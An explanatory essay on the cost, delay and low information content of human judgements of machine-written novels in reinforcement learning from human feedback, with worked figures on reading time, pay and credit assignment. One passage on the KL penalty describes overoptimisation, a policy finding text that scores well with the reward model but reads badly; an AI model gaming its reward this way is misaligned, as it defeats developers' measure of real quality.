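# Slow and Costly Human Evaluation in Training Models to Write Book-Length Text

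## Human feedback and the faults that only a full reading shows

Training from human feedback improves generative models, which produce text, images or sound, by having people judge their output. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama have all used it. It follows a longer first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of writing. After that stage alone, a model can continue almost any passage, though not always usefully. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a half-finished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model with only the first stage of training named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. A model with the later training answered in two sentences and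 stopped.

People can judge a short answer quickly, but a novel takes many hours to read, and its plot may fail only at the end. Some writers therefore see human judgement as what holds back machine-written books. Whether they are right depends partly on how training uses those judgements, and partly on which faults a reader of the whole book notices that a reader of one chapter misses.

### How judgements train a model

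The standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, begins with people writing examples of the desired output, called demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate. OpenAI used about 10,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the recipe. To demonstrate novel writing, someone has to be able to write a whole novel.

Comparisons require less of a person, who only has to say which of the model's two outputs for the same prompt is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research programme for this kind of training, rests on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. That is plausible for fiction, since far more people can recognise a good novel than can write one.

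People cannot judge everything a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes in an output and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

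Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. If the person in the example chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. Enough such choices reverse their order. The calculation doesn't include people's reasons, so rejecting a novel for its last page produces the same data as rejecting it for its prose.

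Reinforcement learning comes last: training that makes outputs with higher scores more likely. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The quantity it maximises is

average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the policy's probabilities for what to write have moved from those it started with. The developer sets β. A large value keeps the policy close to its old way of writing, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase the score. The penalty is there because the reward model only stands in for the people, and a policy that pushes hard enough against it can find text that scores well and reads badly, which researchers call overoptimisation.

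The process then repeats. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, and they kept collecting comparisons on the output of their best current policy. A reward model trained only on an earlier policy's writing may misjudge a later one's.

The score usually applies to the whole response, so the algorithm has to work out which parts contributed to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes it as an advantage that the user can judge the outcome and leave this problem to the algorithm. The problem is fairly easy for a paragraph but harder for a long novel, where one score has to cover more than 100,000 tokens.

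### Cost, delay and distance

If a judgement rests on a full reading, in which a person reads the whole text before judging it, its cost and delay both grow with the length of the text. The cost is the paid human hours the judgement takes, and the delay is the calendar time between producing the text and having the verdict. A hundred readers can judge a hundred novels in the time one reader needs for one, but hiring more readers can't bring the verdict on a single novel sooner than one person can read it. In a training run with several rounds, this wait recurs in every round.

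Evaluators need to read the whole book because some faults are global, meaning that a reader can see them only by relating distant parts of the text. Contradictions and unearned endings are examples. Many other faults are local, such as a clumsy sentence or a muddled fight, and a reader can see these within a single sentence, paragraph or scene.

In an invented novel, Anna is a widow who never learned to read. In chapter 3 she gets a letter from the bank and asks her neighbour to read it aloud. He changes the figures and so buys her farm for half its worth. In chapter 30 she finds her husband's diary and reads that he never trusted the neighbour. Both scenes are well written, and a reader who saw only one of them would be right to rate it highly. But the plot doesn't hold together, because Anna could have read the letter herself if she was able to read the diary.

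Suppose an evaluator compares two drafts of chapter 30. In draft A, Anna reads the diary alone. In draft B, her granddaughter reads it to her, and the scene is a little stiffer. The evaluator prefers A after reading only the chapter, but would prefer B after reading the whole book. If developers collect only the chapter judgements, the reward model learns to score A above B, and reinforcement learning makes scenes like A more likely, even though B is better for the book.

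A rater who read only chapters 3 and 30 could not tell whether there is a fault either. If Anna takes lessons from the schoolteacher in chapter 17, there is none, and the diary scene shows the result of those lessons.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines this kind of contradiction, a continuity error, in logical terms. A statement that the story presents as true is a continuity error if the story's other true statements together imply its negation. Readers also use their own beliefs to make the inference. In Anna's case, they already know that reading a diary takes the same skill as reading a letter. The researchers also created such errors by taking a fact from the first act of a sound story, having a language model rewrite the story with that fact negated, and joining the original first act to the rewritten remainder. Human checkers accepted about 70% of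 the results as real errors. The researchers kept the stories in their main test set under 1,200 words to make the checkers' work easier, which suggests that people find the search taxing even at that length. Someone who reads a whole novel can therefore catch a global fault, but may still miss it.

*Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of narratives that can run to tens of thousands of words, found that models contradicted their own facts, character traits and world rules. Errors about facts and time were the most common. The errors tended to fall around the middle of the story, so a judge who read only the opening and the ending would miss many of them. An automated checker counted the errors, so the counts depend on what it could detect.

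### Surprise and hindsight

An unsatisfying ending is harder to prove than a contradiction, which takes only two conflicting passages and the absence of a third that reconciles them. The literary scholar Katherine Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that fiction depends on what she calls narrative causation, meaning that an event should surprise the reader when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth is shocked to learn from Darcy's letter that she has misjudged him, yet Austen had already included signs of Wickham's evasiveness that the reader can recognize on looking back. Even in a romance, where everyone knows that the couple will end up together, how they get there has to stay unclear until it happens.

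Elkins adds that later events change the meaning of earlier details. In a mystery, a dull dinner party becomes crucial once the reader knows who the murderer is. A judge who reads only an excerpt can therefore be too harsh as well as too lenient, because a clue may look like padding. Elkins compares constructing a plot to an optimisation problem whose success one can judge fully only after the sequence is complete.

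All this makes writing harder too. In ordinary use, a language model does not go back over its prose to add a clue that chapter 30 turns out to need. Elkins grants that some planning occurs. She cites work at Anthropic in which a model writing couplets chose candidate rhyme words before it began the line, but that planning covers only a line or two of verse.

Her argument is about fiction, and she does not measure surprise or inevitability. The nearest numbers she offers come from NoCha, a 2024 test in which models checked claims about novels. They averaged 59.8% accuracy on claims that could be checked against a single sentence and 41.6% on claims that required reasoning across the whole book. As she acknowledges, the test measures reading rather than writing. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

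If she is right, though, AI novels may be weak because the task itself is hard, however good the feedback. Suppose a perfect judge reads ten drafts of a novel, and every ending is unearned. The judge can only pick the least bad, because comparisons rank what the policy already produces. Many rounds of comparison may change the policy a great deal, but only if the drafts differ in the quality that needs to improve.

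Elkins also offers other explanations as hypotheses. Safety training and preference training may both discourage conflict in stories, in which case more feedback of the usual sort could make the fiction blander. Preliminary results from her lab suggest that the same model writes markedly different novels depending on the prompts and the workflow around it. Systems are also beginning to move beyond writing everything in one pass. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a system that plans an outline, keeps a running record of the state of the story, and can search earlier chapters and correct errors as it writes. That should help with errors like the one about Anna's literacy, though it is less clear that it helps with an ending.

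### The bottleneck claim

The claim is that models write worse books than they could because they lack a training signal that comes only from full readings, and developers cannot get enough of those readings. The claim holds only if full readings are scarce relative to the number that training requires and no cheaper source of feedback works as well.

Human judgements of book-length text are likely to be scarce. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) calls human evaluation the gold standard for creative writing but also expensive, slow and prone to disagreement between raters, so one reading may not settle a comparison. Even for summaries of books, Wu and colleagues estimated that judgements based on reading the whole book would each cost over fifty times as much as those they collected. Software can check answers in mathematics and programming, and *StoryAlign* (2026) credits much of the recent progress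 in those fields to training on such checks, but a story has no correct answer to check against. How serious the scarcity is depends on how many judgements training requires. InstructGPT's reward model drew on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and one pair of novels for each would take 66,000 full readings, though a model that already writes fluent chapters may need far fewer.

The condition about substitutes is easier to doubt. An engineering undergraduate makes the case for it in *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student argues that few annotators will read a 500,000-word generated novel just to score it, that excerpts give too little weight to foreshadowing that pays off thirty chapters later, and that model judges may favour prose that resembles their own. The student acknowledges that much of this rests on their own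 reading. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* provides firmer evidence about model judges. When a judge took in a whole story at once, the errors it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. The writing had not necessarily improved, because the judge failed to list every error. The researchers then had the judge look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, checking each one against everything that came before.

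But a substitute for a full reading only has to teach the policy as much for the same money and time, even if some of its verdicts differ. A thousand flawed judgements may do that better than ten sound ones, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. The claim also doesn't apply to local faults. The same undergraduate complains that generated prose drifts towards a fluent, featureless median, and a reader can notice that without finishing the book. If flat prose is most of what is wrong with machine-written novels, developers can use judgements of single chapters to improve it.

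Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how to supervise models on work that is too long or too hard for people to check directly. The difficulty with novels is their length, since an ordinary reader can judge one but seldom has time to judge many.

In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* described a hypothetical user who wants to train a model to write a fantasy novel and would have to read the entire book to reward it. It proposed giving that user assistant models, themselves trained from feedback, to summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace the development of the characters. Each of those jobs is easier than writing a novel. It also warned that the new model may get any aspect the assistants neglect arbitrarily wrong. For example, "The neighbour cheats Anna out of her farm" is an accurate summary of chapter 3, but it omits the one fact that chapter 30 contradicts.

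## What a judgement of a whole book costs in hours, money and time

To test their summarising models, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI paid two people to read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, according to the review site Goodreads. Each reader wrote a summary of the book, then rated the models' summaries and the other reader's. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and writing the summary took over an hour more, so the 80 readings and summaries took more than 1,000 hours in total.

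Most of the judgements in that project were far quicker, because people worked on passages of about 600 tokens, a page or two of print. The researchers estimated that reading a passage would take 2.5 minutes and choosing between two summaries of it 1.5 minutes, for a total of 4 minutes. They usually asked for three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time across all three. In practice, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including its share of the reading.

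Reading and summarising a book takes 13 hours, as long as about 430 of those comparisons. Wu and colleagues give the ratio as "over 50 times" because they measured against a larger unit of work, either writing one summary of a passage or making a set of three comparisons. Across the project, each unit generally took 10 to 15 minutes, and 13 hours is 52 times 15 minutes. They used the same ratio to estimate that people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books in the time they spent producing 100,000 labels (a label is one demonstration or one comparison). Even that estimate is probably too high, since many of the labels were comparisons that took much less than 15 minutes each.

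These timings are only a proxy for how long it takes to judge a generated novel. The readers were reading popular published books, including Barack Obama's memoir, to judge summaries of them. Someone judging a generated novel can skip the summary but has to look for faults, and may have to turn back 200 pages to confirm one. A machine's draft may also be harder to read than a bestseller. On the other hand, a reader can abandon a hopeless draft after five chapters and probably reach the same verdict. Stopping early saves less time as models improve, because the choice between two decent drafts may depend on how they end.

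Novels also vary widely in length. For *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 newly published novels, which averaged 121,000 tokens. The longest was 397,000 tokens. If the average novel takes 12 hours, the longest takes about 39. Earlier collections of rated stories averaged between 79 and 2,500 tokens. Yang and Jin consider that kind of rating impractical beyond 100,000 tokens, and they used reviews that readers had already posted online.

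### How judging time grows

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips of 1 to 2 seconds. People answered in 3 to 5 seconds on average. Five thousand choices took about 5 hours, which the researchers priced at $36 using the US minimum wage. They estimated the computing cost at $25. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which people made in less than an hour. If a pair of novels takes 24 hours to read, 900 comparisons would take 21,600 hours.

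The same researchers found that when clips were very short, people needed a while just to understand what they were seeing. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were more useful for training per clip but less useful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time was still roughly proportional to length.

Judging text also takes longer as the text gets longer. People in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to judge an item from a chat conversation, not counting long pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds, about 7 minutes. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *Reading Subtext* that thoroughly reading a short story of up to 10,000 tokens and evaluating one summary of it can take over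 an hour. Nearly all the extra time goes into reading, and the decision stays short. Asking people to explain their verdicts is therefore more worthwhile for a book than for a chat. Explaining a verdict aloud took people in *PERSONAJUDGE* about 5 minutes, which made a chat judgement six times as long but would add almost nothing to a judgement that takes 24 hours.

People can compare two pictures in seconds. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), participants took an average of 10.71 seconds to choose between two paintings, though there were only five participants. Experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) took longer, with medians of 21 to 28 seconds per pair, but the software made them look at each pair for at least 10 seconds.

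Prices for comparing generated images are in line with the faster figure. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) assumed 5 cents per comparison, which buys 9 seconds of work at $20 an hour. At that price, the 959,000 choices between generated images in Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of human preferences, would cost $47,950. Choosing between two sets of images took people longer in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), at 106 seconds and an average cost of 50 cents.

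### The price of 10,000 comparisons

The table gives the cost of 10,000 comparisons of each of four kinds, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. The first three costs use the measured times above. The time for comparing novels is two 12-hour readings, with no time added for the decision.

| What the person compares | Time for each comparison | Hours for 10,000 | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paintings | 10.71 seconds | about 30 | about $595 |
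| Two summaries of a short passage | 1.8 minutes | 300 | $6,000 |
| Two long answers | 419 seconds | about 1,160 | about $23,300 |
| Two novels | 24 hours | 240,000 | $4.8 million |

Judging the novels costs about 8,000 times as much as judging the paintings and 800 times as much as judging the summaries. The figure for summaries understates the cost of comparing passages of fiction, because two summaries can share one source passage, while two generated passages must each be read. At 2.5 minutes per passage, a person would read for 5 minutes before choosing, and 10,000 comparisons would cost nearly $17,000. Judging novels would still cost almost 300 times as much.

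Pay varies much less than reading time. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) hired 15 people with professional experience of photography, generated images and visual quality for about $10 an hour. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) paid 2 cents a question, based on a rate of $16 an hour, and *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) paid its annotators $30 an hour. Over that range, the bill for novels runs from $2.4 million to $7.2 million.

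People with literary training may expect higher pay. Subbiah and colleagues paid experienced writers $50 for each unpublished story and their ratings of three machine-written summaries of it. They paid a further $1,150 across the study to writers who chose to mark individual errors in the summaries. The $50 isn't an hourly wage, since it also paid for the story, and the writers already knew the text they were judging. But if skilled readers of fiction asked for $50 an hour, 10,000 comparisons would cost $12 million.

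One reader per pair may not be enough either. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* used three people to judge each pair, and doing the same for the novels would raise the cost to $14.4 million at $20 an hour. Checking the judgements would add to that. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), quality inspectors reviewed every annotation of generated images and sent invalid ones back to be redone. An inspector can look at a pair of images in seconds, but would have to read both novels to check a verdict on them properly, which costs as much as the original judgement.

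Xu and colleagues also used a method that would make comparing novels cheaper. Their annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt, and a ranking of n items contains up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This gave them 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts, or about 15 pairs per prompt. A person who ranks four novels reads for 48 hours and produces six comparisons, so each comparison takes 8 hours instead of 24. Ten thousand comparisons would then cost $1.6 million. A model would probably learn less from them than from 10,000 separate comparisons, because some comparisons in a ranking follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The reader also has to remember the first novel well enough to compare it with the fourth.

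Another way to save money is to let judges skip parts of the text. *JudgmentBench* (2026) instructed its judges of legal work to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation and let them skim or search documents of over 100 pages. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 comparisons would cost about $67,000. Skimming may work for a legal document, where a lawyer knows which clauses to look for. But someone skimming the novel about Anna wouldn't know to search for the earlier scene with the letter unless they already suspected that her literacy mattered.

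Most university groups could not afford $4.8 million, but a large AI developer could if better novels were worth that much to the company. Comparing just one pair of novels for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $15.8 million. The price alone doesn't show that developers cannot get enough full readings, but it gives them a strong reason to try cheaper feedback first, particularly because a verdict on a novel would have to teach the model as much as 800 comparisons of passage summaries to be equally good value.

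### Why more readers don't shorten the wait

Paying many people to work in parallel yields many judgements quickly. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024) reports collecting over 2 million human responses to generated images in a few days through the company Rapidata's crowdsourcing system, though this claim is the researchers' own. Novels can also go out to many readers at once. A person who reads for 3 hours a day finishes a pair of novels in 8 days, so 10,000 pairs would take 1,000 readers 80 days or 10,000 readers 8 days, for the same total bill.

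Hiring more people can't shorten those 8 days. If each round of training has to wait for the verdicts from the last, only about 45 rounds fit in a year, even if writing and training take no time.

Longer working days of 6 hours would cut the time for a pair to 4 days and allow about 91 rounds a year. But longer days could tire readers, who may then miss the faults that a full reading is supposed to catch. *Evaluating the Evaluators* limited each expert to 30 images a day to prevent fatigue.

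A developer could also give the two novels to two people, who would each finish in 4 days. Neither could compare the novels, so each would have to give a score. One reader may give a 7 out of 10 to a novel that another would give a 5, so a difference between the two scores may come from the readers. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on their robotics tasks. Splitting the pair halves the delay but makes the judgement less reliable, and adding readers to make up for that costs more money.

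Ranking four novels cuts the cost of each comparison to a third, but one person needs 16 days to read all four, which allows only about 22 rounds a year.

### Overlapping rounds

A developer can keep training the model while people read. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, three processes ran at the same time: the policy kept training, people kept comparing clips, and the reward model kept learning from the comparisons collected so far. Similarly, a policy could write 28 new pairs of novels every day, and 28 readers could start on them. After the first 8 days, 28 comparisons would arrive daily. About 224 people would be reading at any time, and in a year they would complete nearly 10,000 comparisons for the same $4.8 million.

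This keeps the computers running, and the reward model receives new judgements every day instead of every eighth day. But each judgement is of a novel the policy wrote 8 days earlier, so it may be out of date if the policy has changed a lot since then.

Overlap also cannot speed up corrections that depend on one another. Suppose a policy's novels end too abruptly. Readers prefer the drafts with longer endings, and training makes such endings more common, but the new endings turn out to drag. None of the earlier novels had an ending long enough to show this problem, so the developer has to wait for people to read the new ones. Each correction in such a chain takes at least 8 days, so the limit of about 45 a year applies however many batches are in progress.

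With enough readers, collecting all the comparisons before training starts would reduce the waiting to a single period of 8 days. Christiano and colleagues tried something similar and got poor results. On the video game Pong, for example, a policy trained only on early feedback sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. They usually requested comparisons most often at the start and less often as training continued. A developer training a model to write novels could do the same by buying a large batch of comparisons at the start, when a single wait yields thousands of them, and smaller batches later.

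How much the delay matters depends on how many successive corrections the novels need. Five would take 40 days of reading, less than the two months that Xu and colleagues spent collecting their image comparisons. Forty would take 320 days, and a developer could not shorten that by paying readers more.

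## How much a model can learn from one verdict on a book

A comparison of two novels costs 800 times as much as a comparison of passage summaries, and it may not teach a model enough to justify the expense. A verdict on a book provides very little information, and the training algorithm has to determine which parts of the book led to it.

### One number for every token

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, each scored text moves the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes) in this direction:

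(R − b) Σ ∇ log π(token | preceding text)

Here π(token | preceding text) is the probability the policy gave a token it wrote. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest, and Σ adds up the gradients for every token in the text. R is the score, and b is a baseline, often the average score of other texts written for the same prompt.

Suppose a policy's novels score 5 out of 10 on average. If the next one scores 7, R − b is 2, and training pushes up the probability of every token in it. If it scores 4, R − b is −1, and training pushes the probability of every token down. The novel about Anna might score 4 only because of the diary scene in chapter 30, but the letter scene in chapter 3 gets the same −1. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the penalty for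 moving away from the starting model applies at every token, but the reward model's score arrives only at the last one.

The model can still learn. Other novels with good letter scenes will score slightly higher on average, so over enough novels the updates will make good letter scenes more likely. The difficulty is that this takes many novels.

### How noise grows with length

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, analysed this for documents made up of several segments. They assumed that a document's score is the sum of its segments' scores, so the update for one segment depends on

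its own score + the scores of all the other segments

and everything after the plus sign is noise as far as that segment is concerned. If the segments' scores vary independently and by similar amounts, a segment's own score accounts for only 1/T of the variation in the total, where T is the number of segments. In a novel with 40 chapters, that is 2.5%. Measuring the effect of a change to one chapter would then take about 40 times as many novels as it would if each chapter had its own score.

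When the T segments tend to be good or bad together, the variance of the total grows with T² instead of T. This may do less harm than the researchers suggest by treating it as more noise. If all 40 chapters are equally dull, one low score is fair to each of them. A single verdict can therefore teach a model about flat prose throughout a book more easily than about one bad chapter.

In an experiment, Xu and colleagues trained models to write research reports of about 6,400 tokens, with about four sections each. In one version of the training, each report received a single score. In the other, the model wrote eight versions of a section to follow the same preceding text, and each version received its own score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the scores. On a benchmark of research reports, the largest model got 35.85 points before training, 36.03 after training on single scores, and 38.84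 after training on section scores. Three people also ranked the reports for 100 queries, and they preferred the section-trained model to the one trained on single scores in 56% of comparisons. The human results are weaker but more convincing, because Gemini scored both the training and the benchmark.

To test whether section scores help simply because they are more detailed, the researchers scored each section of a smaller model's reports but applied the total to the whole report. That raised the benchmark result from 33.42 to 34.16, while applying each score to its own section raised it to 35.61. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from matching each score to its section.

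These reports are about a nineteenth as long as an average novel, which suggests that credit assignment would be a bigger problem for novels. But the assumption that the parts add up to the whole is also less safe for a novel, because a contradiction like the one about Anna's reading lowers the book's score without lowering any single chapter's.

### Dividing one score among many chapters

There are several methods for dividing a final score among the steps that led to it. *TRACE* (2026) gives a short history of them, starting with temporal-difference learning in 1988, which estimates how much each step changes the expected result. For a novel, a second model could predict the final score after every chapter. If its prediction is 7 before chapter 30 and 5 after it, chapter 30 gets −2. RUDDER (2019) gives the reward to the decisions that made the final outcome predictable.

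Fiction is difficult for such methods, as Elkins's example of the dull dinner party in a mystery shows. The predicted score may fall at the party and rise again when the murderer turns out to have been a guest. The changes add up to the right total, but the revelation gets some of the credit that belongs to the dinner, and training discourages the model from planting such clues. A better predictor would recognise the clue straight away, but learning to do so would require many finished novels with verdicts, which developers lack.

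Newer methods use the model's own knowledge to divide the score among its actions. In *Self-Credit* (2026), a model carrying out long searches summarises its progress and cites the turns that mattered. The algorithm compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives more credit to the ones that seem to have helped. *RELACE* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to each of its actions with and without information about the outcome. Both papers report better results than earlier methods on their own tasks, which did not include fiction.

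*RELACE* warns that its scores measure how relevant an action looks in hindsight, which may differ from what the action caused. In Anna's case, the scores would probably point to the diary scene. But the best correction may be to add reading lessons in chapter 17, and no method can assign blame to a scene the policy never wrote.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each part with its average contribution across all possible combinations of parts. Forty chapters have over a trillion combinations, so the method has to approximate, and even then only an automated judge could do the scoring. These methods all divide a single verdict using a model's guesses about what mattered, so they add no information about what the reader thought of the book and work only as well as those guesses.

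### Less than one bit

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses this measure to compare training methods. A model that learns by predicting existing text can learn at most about 16 bits from each token early in training and about 3 bits later. A model that learns from success or failure gets at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. If attempts run to 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord concludes that moving from the first method to the second reduces what a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

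The novels that Yang and Jin collected averaged 121,000 tokens. At 3 bits per token, a model could learn up to 363,000 bits from predicting the text of a novel of that length, but at most 1 bit from a reader's decision to accept or reject it.

Readers also make mistakes, which lowers the figure further. In the study by Wu and colleagues, two people who had read the same book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which machine-written summary was better. Suppose two readers comparing the same pair of novels also agree 80% of the time. Suppose too that one novel really is better, and that each reader picks it with probability p, independently of the other reader and whichever novel it is. The readers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

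p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

This gives p ≈ 0.89. If either novel was equally likely to be the better one, the information in one reader's verdict is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.49 bits

Comparing two novels takes 24 hours, so it yields about 0.02 bits of information per hour. Comparing summaries of short passages takes 1.8 minutes and, with equally reliable judges, yields about 16 bits per hour. At $20 an hour, one bit costs nearly $1,000 when judges compare novels and about $1.20 when they compare summaries of passages.

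Agreement about novels may be lower, because tastes differ. At 60% agreement, each reader would be right 72% of the time, and a verdict would carry only 0.15 bits. Weak drafts could lower agreement further, since Wu and colleagues found that people agreed less when working from less coherent text. But high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two readers who both miss the contradiction about Anna may agree on the wrong verdict.

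The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has added that the information in a verdict depends on how often the model succeeds. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post responding to both him and Ord, accepts this point. On average, a pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 10% of the time, and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. If readers thought only one generated novel in 100 was worth publishing, the model would learn very little from most of their verdicts.

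*sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' responses to this kind of argument, includes Rishabh Agarwal's point that confirming a very rare good solution should change a model more than confirming a common one. Confirming a one-in-100 success would provide 6.6 bits of information, but readers would need about 1,200 hours on average to find one. Comparisons partly avoid this problem, because a reader can usually tell which of two bad novels is better.

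A reward model trained on people's comparisons can score as many novels as the developer can afford to generate, so 10,000 human comparisons may lead to millions of scores for the policy to learn from. But at 0.49 bits each, those comparisons contain fewer than 5,000 bits about what readers prefer. The reward model has to get the rest of its knowledge of good fiction from its earlier training on text.

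### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning has worked well despite these figures. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that one mathematics training run provided at most 320,000 bits, from 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. Training a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion in the model, as the argument would predict. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that models often improve strongly in as few as ten steps of reinforcement learning. It suggests that predicting text provides many bits, most of which have little to do with the task, while a score provides very few, all of which concern success. The post describes itself as speculative, and it assumes that the score measures exactly what the developer wants.

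Ord's figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and he also concedes that some bits are worth much more than others. For example, a model can use many bits to learn the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Wu and colleagues had already tested this with human feedback in 2021. They compared having people write more demonstration summaries of short passages with having them compare summaries. They estimated that a comparison carried less than 1 bit of information and a demonstration potentially thousands. The same trained workers produced both. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model on a quarter, half or all of their demonstrations. For the models trained on a quarter and on half, they then collected about as many comparisons of each model's output as it had demonstrations, and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

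With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the model did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. So after the first 10,000 demonstrations, adding 10,000 comparisons improved the model more than adding 10,000 demonstrations, even though the comparisons contained far fewer bits.

A comparison also took less time than a demonstration, 1.8 minutes compared with about 6.5, including reading, for a demonstration. Training the better model therefore took roughly 1,400 hours of human work, while training the one that used only demonstrations took about 2,200.

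This is good evidence against judging feedback only by how many bits it contains, but weaker evidence about novels. The summaries were at most 128 tokens long, so the algorithm could fairly easily link a score to the part of the summary responsible for it. Wu and colleagues expected that learning to summarise whole books directly would be much harder, because the model would have to trace successes and failures across an extremely long text. The advantage of comparisons also appeared only once the policy was fairly good. A policy that already writes sound novels with occasional weak endings might learn a lot from a few thousand verdicts, but one that has never produced an earned ending probably would not.

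### Asking readers for more than a verdict

A person who has spent 24 hours reading two novels knows far more about them than which one is better. As Susan Zhang argues in *sft v rl*, the limit of about one bit per attempt comes from using a single pass-or-fail reward for the whole text, and reinforcement learning can use richer rewards.

Numerical ratings add a little. A rating from 1 to 7 can carry at most 2.8 bits, but when Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict ratings, it was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. Marked passages could add more, and they help with credit assignment. If the main fault is equally likely to be in any of 40 chapters, naming the right one provides 5.3 bits. If the fault involves two chapters, such as 3 and 30, naming the pair provides 9.6 bits. Either is many times more than the verdict provides, and the reader can supply it in a few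 minutes.

However, this information helps only if the training method can use it. Wu and colleagues asked people to highlight errors in summaries and label each as a problem of accuracy, coherence or coverage. They trained a model on these highlights and then used it as the starting point for a reward model, but this did not improve the reward model. They described the work as very exploratory and remained optimistic about the approach. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using marked errors than against marking errors.

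Written critiques can explain a fault as well as locate it. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a system to write better prompts for other models and gave it written critiques of its earlier failures. With the critiques, the system needed less than half as many training steps as before. The researchers argue that critiques rule out failed approaches that a system given only a score would have to try one by one. A critique of Anna's story might read "She can't read in chapter 3, so show her learning or have someone else read the diary." A policy could try either correction immediately. Prompts are much shorter than novels, though, and a policy can test a new prompt without waiting days for a reader.

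### When the verdict arrives late

If the policy keeps training during the 8 days that a reader needs for a pair of novels, the verdict will apply to an older version of it. This is a problem if the developer uses the verdict to update the policy directly, because the update formula assumes that the current policy wrote the text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that language models are very sensitive to outdated text in training, which can stall progress or make training unstable. In principle, the developer can correct for this by weighting each old novel by the probability that the new policy would write it, divided by the probability that the old one would. But this weight is the product of the ratios for every token, so small changes compound. If training has made each token of a 121,000-token novel just 0.01% more likely, the weight is 1.0001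 to the power of 121,000, or about 180,000, and that novel counts far more than the others in the update. Developers can cap such weights, but then the correction is no longer exact.

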